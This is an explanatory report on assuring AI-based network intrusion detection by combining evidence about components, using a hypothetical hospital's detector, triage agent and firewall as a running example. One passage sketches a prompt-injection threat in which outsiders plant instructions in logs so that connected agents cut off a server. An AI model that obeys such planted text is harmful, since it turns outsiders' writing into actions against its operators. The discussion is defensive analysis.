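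| Pair | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD3, Snort with custom rules | 53 | 56 | 10 | 22 |
| ACD1, Scalp | 15 | 102 | 8 | 11 |
| ACD3, Scalp | 53 | 102 | 46 | 40 |
| Scalp, Snort with custom rules | 102 | 56 | 56 | 42 |

Together, ACD3 and Snort missed less than half as many attacks as they would have if their misses were independent. Snort caught every attack that Scalp did, so adding Scalp to it caught no more. Algaith and colleagues found that pairs monitoring different parts of a system generally did better than pairs monitoring the same part. But Scalp and Snort also monitor different parts, so a buyer can't work out a pair's joint miss rate from product descriptions. These attacks were all of one type and came from one tool, so the counts are weak evidence about other attacks.

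Such measurements also become outdated as makers update their signatures. For this reason, Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2024) argue for long-term assessment in *A Perspective-Retrospective Analysis of Diversity*. They compared Snort with its rival Suricata using rules collected over four years.

### Evidence from the wrong inputs

A component's test result can be correct but misleading if the component's inputs in use differ from those in the test. Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Its estimate of the aircraft's heading was correct for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers combined these error rates with models of the steering and the aircraft's motion to calculate the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline over 40 time steps. This probability was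 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark for an aircraft that almost always starts on the centreline. Pooling all the images gave 31%, which is much too high for bright light and much too low for the dark.

A network detector's performance can vary widely between settings. In tests by Algaith and colleagues on three applications, GreenSQL, which monitors database queries, caught 12% of the attacks on one, 63% on another and all of them on the third. No single recall figure would have been accurate for all three applications.

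The hospital's triage agent has a similar problem. Its contract allows it to pass on five false alerts out of 10,000. Suppose its maker verified this on alerts created from ordinary benign traffic. In practice, the detector's false alerts come from the benign flows that look most like attacks. If the agent closes only 99% of those, it passes on 100 a day, and the automatic block cuts off 100 harmless connections instead of five. This can happen even though the detector meets its contract and the number of alerts is within the agent's limit, because the agent's assumption restricts how many alerts arrive but not what kind.

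### Failures that no component has alone

The contracts above run in one direction, from detector to agent to block. In a real network, the block also changes the traffic the detector monitors. Suppose a block wrongly cuts off a backup, and the backup program tries to reconnect every ten seconds. That adds 8,640 short, failed connections a day, which look much like a scan. If the detector flags them all, the agent receives far more than 10,100 alerts and may start missing real ones. A single wrong block, which the contracts allow, has then broken the detector's assumption that live traffic resembles the test traffic.

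Păsăreanu and colleagues note that rules exist for components that depend on each other in a circle, but these rules require an inductive argument that if every component has kept its guarantee so far, each will also keep it at the next step. That argument fails for the backup. The hospital could repair it by making the detector ignore retries after a block, but an attacker might then disguise an attack as retries.

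Permissions can also combine in dangerous ways. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. At the hospital, the triage agent reads text written by outsiders but can't block anything, and the blocking component, which can cut off a server, never reads such text. If the two are connected, an outsider might be able to cut off the payroll server by planting instructions in a log.

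The paper concludes that validating components individually and then connecting them gives no formal guarantee about the system. That is true if the evidence for each component doesn't account for the others. Contracts can still work, because they restrict what passes between components. For instance, the block could accept only orders supported by a record that outsiders can't write to.

Thresholds that are sensible separately can also conflict. Suppose the hospital's analysts can check 50 false alerts a day, and two makers each tune a detector to raise 50. Running both and accepting an alert from either could produce up to 100 a day. If the hospital raises the thresholds to get back to 50, the makers' miss rates no longer apply. If it accepts only alerts that both detectors raise, it stays within the limit, but two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss between 5% and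 10%.

Algaith's counts show how large this trade-off can be. ACD1 raised false alarms on 11 of 45 benign actions and Scalp on four. When an alarm from either was enough, they raised 13 false alarms and missed eight of the 136 attacks. When both had to agree, they raised two false alarms and missed 109 attacks.

Makers of successive components can make the opposite mistake. A detector's maker might choose a low threshold, expecting an agent to remove the false alerts. The agent's maker, expecting the detector to be precise, might instruct the agent to close doubtful alerts. Analysts would then never see many of the real attacks that the low threshold was meant to catch.

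### What a theory of composition lacks

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this problem. It covers vehicles, drones and robots, but the four gaps it identifies in the theory also apply to network defence.

One gap is how to write contracts for components that are right only some of the time. An ordinary contract is either kept or broken, but a recall of 95% is an average, so a single missed attack doesn't show whether the detector has met it. Another gap is how uncertainty should pass between components. At the hospital, a flow's score of 0.93 becomes an alert, and the alert becomes a verdict. The firewall receives only an order to block, so it can't treat doubtful cases more cautiously.

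Zheng and colleagues also want better methods for abstraction refinement, which means adding detail to a simplified model when it is too coarse. Watson and colleagues did this when they separated bright images from dark ones. For the hospital, this would mean a contract with separate limits for different kinds of alert. The fourth gap is how to renew assurance piece by piece after someone replaces a component. If the updated component meets the same contract and the results it passes on keep the same meaning, only the affected evidence should need renewing.

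The problem of combining different kinds of evidence underlies these gaps. The hospital might have a proof that its detector flags one kind of scan, a recall figure from a public recording and two weeks of shadow running. Zheng and colleagues oppose merging such evidence into one confidence score, because a proof and a field record support different claims under different assumptions. They propose that interfaces pass on each result's assumptions, uncertainty and origin, which would require tools to record and transmit this information. Their paper is a plan and includes no experiment showing that assurance built this way still holds after an update.

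### Where composition already works

Composition is most successful when each guarantee is absolute within its stated conditions. Watson and colleagues' rules show why. If a system fails with probability at most ε in each period, and always ends a period in a state from which the same limit applies, then over *k* periods the limit is

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

If ε is 1%, the limit reaches 63% after 100 periods, whereas it stays at zero if ε is zero. Watson and colleagues proved that ε is zero for a simulated racing car on straight track, but they did not prove this for left turns.

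Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, go further. They divide a system into a neural network *N*, the ordinary software *S* around it, and a model *W* of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they find a property ψ of the network alone and prove two statements:

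ψ(*N*), and for every function *f*, if ψ(*f*) then Φ(*W*(*S*(*f*)))

A solver proves the first statement. People prove the second in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a written proof. One of their examples is a car in a crosswind, whose network steers using its latest two position readings, *x*₀ and *x*₁. The car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, and the network satisfies

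|*N*(*x*) + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. The proof needs to know nothing else about the network.

Their main result concerns a device that doses patients with the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and sets the dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. Marabou, the solver that Flood and colleagues used on traffic detectors, verified a version of ψ for the network. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq shows that any network with property ψ keeps the patient's drug concentration within the limit, however many doses it gives. After retraining the network, a developer would have to rerun the solver but could keep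 the proof unchanged, which is the intended benefit of composable assurance.

The guarantee covers only patients who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms. It treats the body as a single container of blood and requires each dose to be given after the previous one has peaked. Rocq doesn't check the solver's part of the proof, so the guarantee also depends on the solver's answer being correct. The property concerns only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug could satisfy it.

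The two proofs also seem slightly mismatched. In the file that passes the solver's result to Rocq, a network may give a patient near the limit any dose above zero and below 0.001. Read literally, that allows a patient exactly at the limit to go very slightly over it, which the Rocq theorem rules out. Daggitt and colleagues mention adapting the specification because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities. The excess would be medically trivial, but a buyer relying on composed proofs would want a tool to check that the property assumed in one proof is exactly the one proved in the other.

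Flood and colleagues have already done the first half of this for network defence by proving rules about small traffic detectors. The second half is harder because there are no equations for what an intruder will do next, as there are for how a drug leaves the blood. Nobody can therefore write a model *W* that implies a recall of 95%.

The hospital can get an absolute guarantee about the harm its own defence could do. It could put a short program between the agent and the firewall that never blocks machines on a protected list, allows at most five blocks in any hour, and ends each block after 30 minutes. Whatever the agent orders, the blocks started in any hour can then cause at most 150 minutes of disconnection in total, and none for the protected machines. An engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the language model, so the proof would still hold after every model update.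 According to *AI Sandboxes*, a wrapper of this kind can enforce a safety limit around an unverified component, but there must also be evidence that the wrapper itself works, for example that it acts in time and that nothing can bypass it.

The same limits also reduce protection. If the system can block only five machines an hour and an intruder takes over six in that time, the sixth stays connected. An attacker who first triggers five false blocks won't be blocked for the rest of the hour.

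## Progress towards reusable evidence about AI components

To combine assurances about components, a buyer needs evidence that makers can pass on with each one. This evidence can show where a component came from, whether anyone has altered it, or how it behaves. Existing tools handle the first two fairly well, but the third is much harder to reuse. A hospital needs evidence about behaviour to know how many attacks a detector will catch.

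### The precedent of Common Criteria

Common Criteria, the certification scheme for security products, has long had rules for products made of certified parts. Suppose a certified detector runs on another company's certified operating system. The operating system is the base component, and the detector is the dependent component because it relies on the operating system, for example to protect its files. According to Common Criteria (2022), the separate certificates give no formal assurance about how the two interact or about vulnerabilities that combining them might introduce.

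One way to get that assurance is a composed assurance package, or CAP. The developer lists the base component's interfaces that the detector relies on and explains why the combination is sound. A laboratory then tests those interfaces and looks for new vulnerabilities, using results from the earlier evaluations. The lowest of the three levels, CAP-A, requires the least design information and doesn't involve the base component's developer. CAP-B and CAP-C require more detail and a deeper vulnerability analysis. Even CAP-C covers only attackers of "Enhanced-Basic" ability, which a state-backed intruder would probably exceed. This limit applies however strong the separate components are, because the laboratory doesn't receive enough design information to go further.

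The other way is composite evaluation, which certifiers developed for smart cards, where one company adds software to another's certified chip. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), a set of rules for certifiers, describes composite evaluation as widely used for smart cards and the CAPs as unsuitable for them. Composite evaluation has no upper limit on the attacker's ability. The laboratory that evaluated the chip writes a special report for the laboratory that evaluates the finished card. The second laboratory can reuse that report for at most 18 months. In a chain of components, the limit applies to the oldest report. Certifiers can demand a new assessment sooner if attack methods change substantially.

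The rules also allow the special report to go to the second laboratory and its certification body, but not to the company that writes the card's software. A detector's maker could use the same arrangement to disclose known evasions to an evaluator without revealing them to competitors. The 18-month limit would transfer less well to detectors, because a chip stays the same while attacks improve, but a detector retrained weekly would go through about 78 versions in that time.

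In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) measured how often certified products build on one another. They searched the documents of 5,394 products for references to other certificates and trained a classifier to identify the reason for each reference. About 62% of smart-card products reused certified components in some way. Among other products, which presumably include firewalls, the figure was 2.8%, or 69 products. These figures include products that only share a part or reuse some evaluation results, so fewer products contain a whole certified component.

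Reuse can spread faults as well as evidence. The most widely reused product was an Infineon chip that 77 other certified products relied on, directly or indirectly. It came with a software library affected by ROCA, a flaw in how it generated encryption keys.

Both sets of rules are still in force. The April 2026 edition of this part of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, keeps the composed and composite packages. In the EU, ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) collects supporting documents for smart cards.

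ECSO's *European Cyber Security Certification* (2020) extends the idea to products certified under different schemes by using a "statement of compatibility", which gives the conditions under which a finished product can rely on a certified component's security functions without re-evaluation. The statement resembles the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract. For a chip, the condition might be that the software calls a certain function before using a key. The maker of a detector would have to describe the traffic on which the detector's recall figure holds.

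In *SoK*, a review of failures in Common Criteria evaluations, Patel (2026) explains why such evidence is difficult to produce. A laboratory can check a claim about encryption against a list of algorithms and key sizes, but a classifier's behaviour can't be listed. Patel writes that it isn't clear what a security requirement for a classifier should assert.

### Bills of materials and signed models

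An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, such as the model and its version, the training data, the software libraries and the supplier of each. Phil Venables asked for something similar at the 2019 workshop. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and data sets.

Many buyers lack this information. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, reports a survey of only 18 people. About 14 of them (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain.

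A bill of materials is only the maker's own statement, but it could help the hospital choose a second detector. If both products' bills list CIC-IDS2017 as training data, the detectors may miss the same attacks, and the hospital should test them together before relying on the second to catch what the first misses. The test is still needed if the bills list different data, because detectors trained on different data can also share weaknesses.

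A digital signature lets the hospital check the listed files. The maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the model changes, and signs it with a secret key. The hospital recomputes the hash from the file it received and checks the signature against it with the maker's public key. If the signature matches the hash, the file came from the holder of the secret key and nobody has changed it since it was signed.

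Plexal and GCSCC describe a 2022 attack that such a check could have stopped. Attackers uploaded a malicious package that imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and stole data from people who installed the package. If the developers had signed the real component and users' software had required that signature, the imitation would have failed the check.

A signature doesn't protect against mistakes or tampering that happened before signing. If an attacker poisons the training data, the maker will sign the poisoned model. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 would also have passed a signature check, because the faulty file was the one CrowdStrike meant to send.

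### Composable attestation

Attestation extends this kind of check to a running system. The system produces cryptographic evidence of which components it contains, and a verifier compares that evidence with the expected list. *Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, March 2026) proposes a way to do this for many components at once, so that a change to one doesn't require checking all the others again.

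Their main construction is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the hashes of the hospital's sensor software, detector model, threshold file and agent instructions, and let *H* be the hash function. The proof for the whole system is the single value at the top of the tree, called the root:

root = *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*))

If anyone replaces the detector model, *b* changes and so does the root. To show that a particular model belongs to the system, the hospital needs to provide only *a* and *H*(*c*, *d*), which a verifier can combine with *b* to recompute the root. With 1,000 components, about ten such values would be enough.

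Sun and Evans also describe accumulators, which represent any number of components with one fixed-size value, and multi-signatures, which merge signatures from several makers into one. They suggest running the AI in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. Without such protection, an intruder who controlled the firewall could make it report the old hashes.

Sun and Evans require that a verifier be able to relate the proof for a combined system to the proofs for its parts. They also want the result to be the same whatever the order of the components, and suggest sorting the hashes first. These two aims conflict in the tree they describe. If one maker supplies *a* and *c* and another supplies *b* and *d*, their separate roots are *H*(*a*, *c*) and *H*(*b*, *d*). The sorted tree for all four needs *H*(*a*, *b*) and *H*(*c*, *d*), which nobody can compute from the two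 roots alone. The hospital could hash the two roots together instead, but the result would then depend on who supplied which part. Sun and Evans report no experiment, so the resources needed to run the scheme on a real system are unknown.

Attestation certifies which files the hospital is running, but not whether those files detect attacks. It would still make evidence about behaviour more useful. If a laboratory put the root in its test report, the hospital could check whether it was running the tested combination, and would immediately see that a retrained model was untested. Patel recommends that security devices have a command that reports whether they are in their certified configuration, and this command could use an attestation to check.

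### The Composable Assurance Framework

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao goes further and tries to make evidence about behaviour composable. The paper, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2026, expresses each test result as an assertion with six fields that software can read. The table shows Zhao's example for an image classifier and how the same fields might describe a traffic detector.

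| Field | Zhao's image classifier | A traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to adversarial changes | Robustness to adversarial changes |
| Description | The property in plain language | The property in plain language |
| Metric | Accuracy under a standard attack, ε = 0.5 | Recall under PGD, ε = 0.05 |
| Value | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Evidence | Hash of the model and a link to the test log | Hash of the model and a link to the test log |
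| Context | Model design, image data set, software version | Neural network, traffic from a law office |

Three kinds of rule combine these assertions. One kind, propagation rules, updates an assertion when a component changes. In Zhao's example, a chatbot's collection of 8,000 documents is 95% accurate, and its developers add 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The rule takes the weighted average, 92%. The same calculation would work for the labels on 10,000 training flows, but it wouldn't predict the detector's recall, which also depends on which 800 labels are wrong. The errors might be spread over all the traffic, or they might be concentrated on one attack tool, so that the detector learns to ignore it.

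Aggregation rules combine components that work in parallel. If two models vote and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests the minimum, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. Like the weakest-link rule, this estimate can be too optimistic. If a verdict needs both models to be right, both could be right in as few as 40% of cases.

Dependency rules make one assertion valid only if others hold. For example, a score for a chatbot's search model counts only if the log shows that training finished properly. A hospital could use such a rule to reject a detector's recall figure if the sensor version differed from the one tested. After a change, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on the changed part.

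#### A score from another network

Suppose the hospital combines the detector in the table with another that has a robustness score of 0.8 on the hospital's own traffic. Under the minimum rule, the pair scores 0.6. The hospital's policy requires at least 0.5, so the software approves the pair.

The detector scored 0.6 at a law office, but it might score 0.2 on hospital traffic if it transfers as poorly as Li's certified detectors did. Using the lower of the two scores is cautious only if both apply to the network where the pair will run.

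Even the attack may differ if ε is scaled to the range of the training data, as in Li's tests. If the largest flow is 10 megabytes at the law office and 1 gigabyte at the hospital, an ε of 0.05 allows a change of half a megabyte in the first test and 50 megabytes in the second, though the metric field would be identical in both assertions.

The context field has the information needed to notice the first problem, but Zhao's worked rules combine only the values. The general definition lets a rule use the whole assertion, so a developer could add a context check. Requiring identical contexts would be safe but would prevent almost all reuse, since no two networks have the same traffic. Allowing similar contexts requires a definition of "similar" that predicts how well a detector transfers, and the experiments on public recordings haven't produced one. For now, the rule should return "unknown"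 and indicate that the detector needs a test at the hospital.

#### The chatbot case study

Zhao's evaluation is an illustrative case study of a chatbot. Once the chatbot is in use, a monitoring service checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds that the share with factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert above 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the software does both. The paper mentions a prototype but gives no measurements of how well the rules predict the behaviour of a real combined system.

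The automatic response may not help in this example, because Zhao attributes the errors to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly, and an older version would probably have the same gap. A network detector's missed attacks would also be much harder for a monitoring service to count than a chatbot's factual errors.

### An assurance case for a traffic detector

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. It can include judgements that a combination rule can't. Many authors divide it into claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

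The hospital's main claim might be that, on current traffic, its detector flags nine in ten thefts of more than 10 megabytes and raises at most 50 false alerts a day. If the hospital has staged more thefts and solved the earlier problem with backups, its case could rest on four smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs the system that the testers examined | The hashes match those in the test report | Somebody may have changed a setting that the hashes don't cover |
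| The detector flags at least 90% of staged thefts | It flagged 96 of 100 | The testers may have used only one tool |
| The staged thefts resemble real ones | An outside expert compared them with known incidents | Every staged theft finished within an hour |
| False alerts never exceed 50 a day | The highest count in 28 days of shadow running was 46 | A new scanner could change the traffic |

The argument is that the detector should catch real thefts at about the same rate as staged ones, if the tested system is the one in use and the staged thefts resemble real ones. The detector caught 96 of 100 staged thefts, which shows with 95% confidence that its recall on such thefts is above 90%.

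A reviewer should still reject the main claim as written, because the tests didn't include slow thefts. The hospital can stage some slow thefts or limit its claim to thefts that finish within an hour. The claim about false alerts is also too strong, because the hospital could see 28 good days even if false alerts exceeded the limit on about one day in ten. It could instead claim that false alerts stay within the limit on at least 85% of days.

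Another hospital with the same product could reuse the structure of this argument, the list of objections, the scripts for staging thefts and the vendor's signatures. It would have to collect its own evidence about false alerts, and probably about detection too.

### Frameworks and templates for assurance cases

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, January 2024) proposed a template for assuring AI that government agencies buy from outside suppliers. The report, written for the Alan Turing Institute, drew on interviews with 28 people and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The supplier and the customer fill in a "system card" together, and the finished card serves as the assurance case. It covers the origin of the data and models, precision and recall at different thresholds, security tests and plans for monitoring.

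Powell and Oswald anticipated the problem with reuse. An agency that moves an algorithm to a new setting or combines it with other AI must at least update the card with new evidence, and may have to start again. They quote Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues' warning that statistical guarantees may not hold when systems are combined. They also recommend contracts that give customers a right to audit. Without that right, a supplier may refuse to disclose the test data behind its figures. They listed a model assurance case for autonomous agents in cyber defence as future work.

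*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a US defence framework, sets out a process rather than a template. Every assurance case starts with the same main claim, that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope without unacceptable risk. Developers first define smaller claims and plan how to support them, then test and improve the system until the people responsible accept the case. After release, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

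The framework is meant to speed up adoption by letting developers reuse existing safety and security documents in one argument. Kapusta and colleagues give an example of what separate reviews can miss. Penetration testers may look for ordinary software flaws and never try manipulated inputs, while a safety board checks only a robot's mechanical parts. The robot passes both reviews, although a manipulated input could make it move dangerously. The framework doesn't prescribe test methods or acceptable levels of risk, and it leaves templates and worked examples to future work.

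In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review 112 studies and develop reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case. They argue that older safety cases assume a system with a fixed specification and known ways of failing. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and the system's owner may not control a supplier's updates to the model. The hospital's triage agent has this problem if it relies on another company's language model.

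Lee and colleagues also offer four patterns for common difficulties, such as frequent updates and the lack of reliable answers to test against. Where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. The hospital could make this argument for a retrained detector by running the old and new versions on the same staged attacks. But if nobody had properly tested the old detector, the comparison wouldn't show that the new one was good enough. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments are weaker than deductive ones.

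They call their approach "composable", by which they mean only that developers can fit pieces of an argument together. Two well-written pieces can still rest on contradictory assumptions, like those of the detector's maker and the agent's maker in the earlier example. Their case study is of a government system for evaluating tenders, so it provides no evidence about network defence.

### Adoption in network security

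Vendors of certified network products already reuse one kind of component evidence, validation certificates for encryption algorithms. Patel, who has evaluated such products, explains that US policy requires a separate certificate for each algorithm a vendor claims if NIST runs a validation programme for it. A firewall maker can therefore rely on a certificate for an encryption library that another company wrote.

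This reuse often fails even though encryption has exactly correct outputs. Patel describes certificates that cover the library but not the key size used in the product, that apply to a different processor, or that predate the latest patch. In each case the evaluation stops until the vendor resolves the mismatch. A recall figure measured on another network has a similar mismatch, but no equivalent rule requires the evaluator to stop.

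None of the works discussed in this section identifies a network security product in use whose detection performance was established by combining evidence about its components. Such a product may still exist, because none of the works surveyed the market for one and vendors may keep their evidence private. Some of the 69 products that Janovsky and colleagues found outside the smart-card field may be firewalls. But even a firewall built from certified parts may have no certified recall, because its vendor doesn't have to claim a recall figure.

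Patel points out that laboratories learn a lot about which functions they tested thoroughly, but buyers mostly see only whether a product is certified. A machine-readable certificate might include the tested configuration and the limits of the tests. Patel considers the format the easier part of the problem and doubts that purchasing departments would use the extra information.
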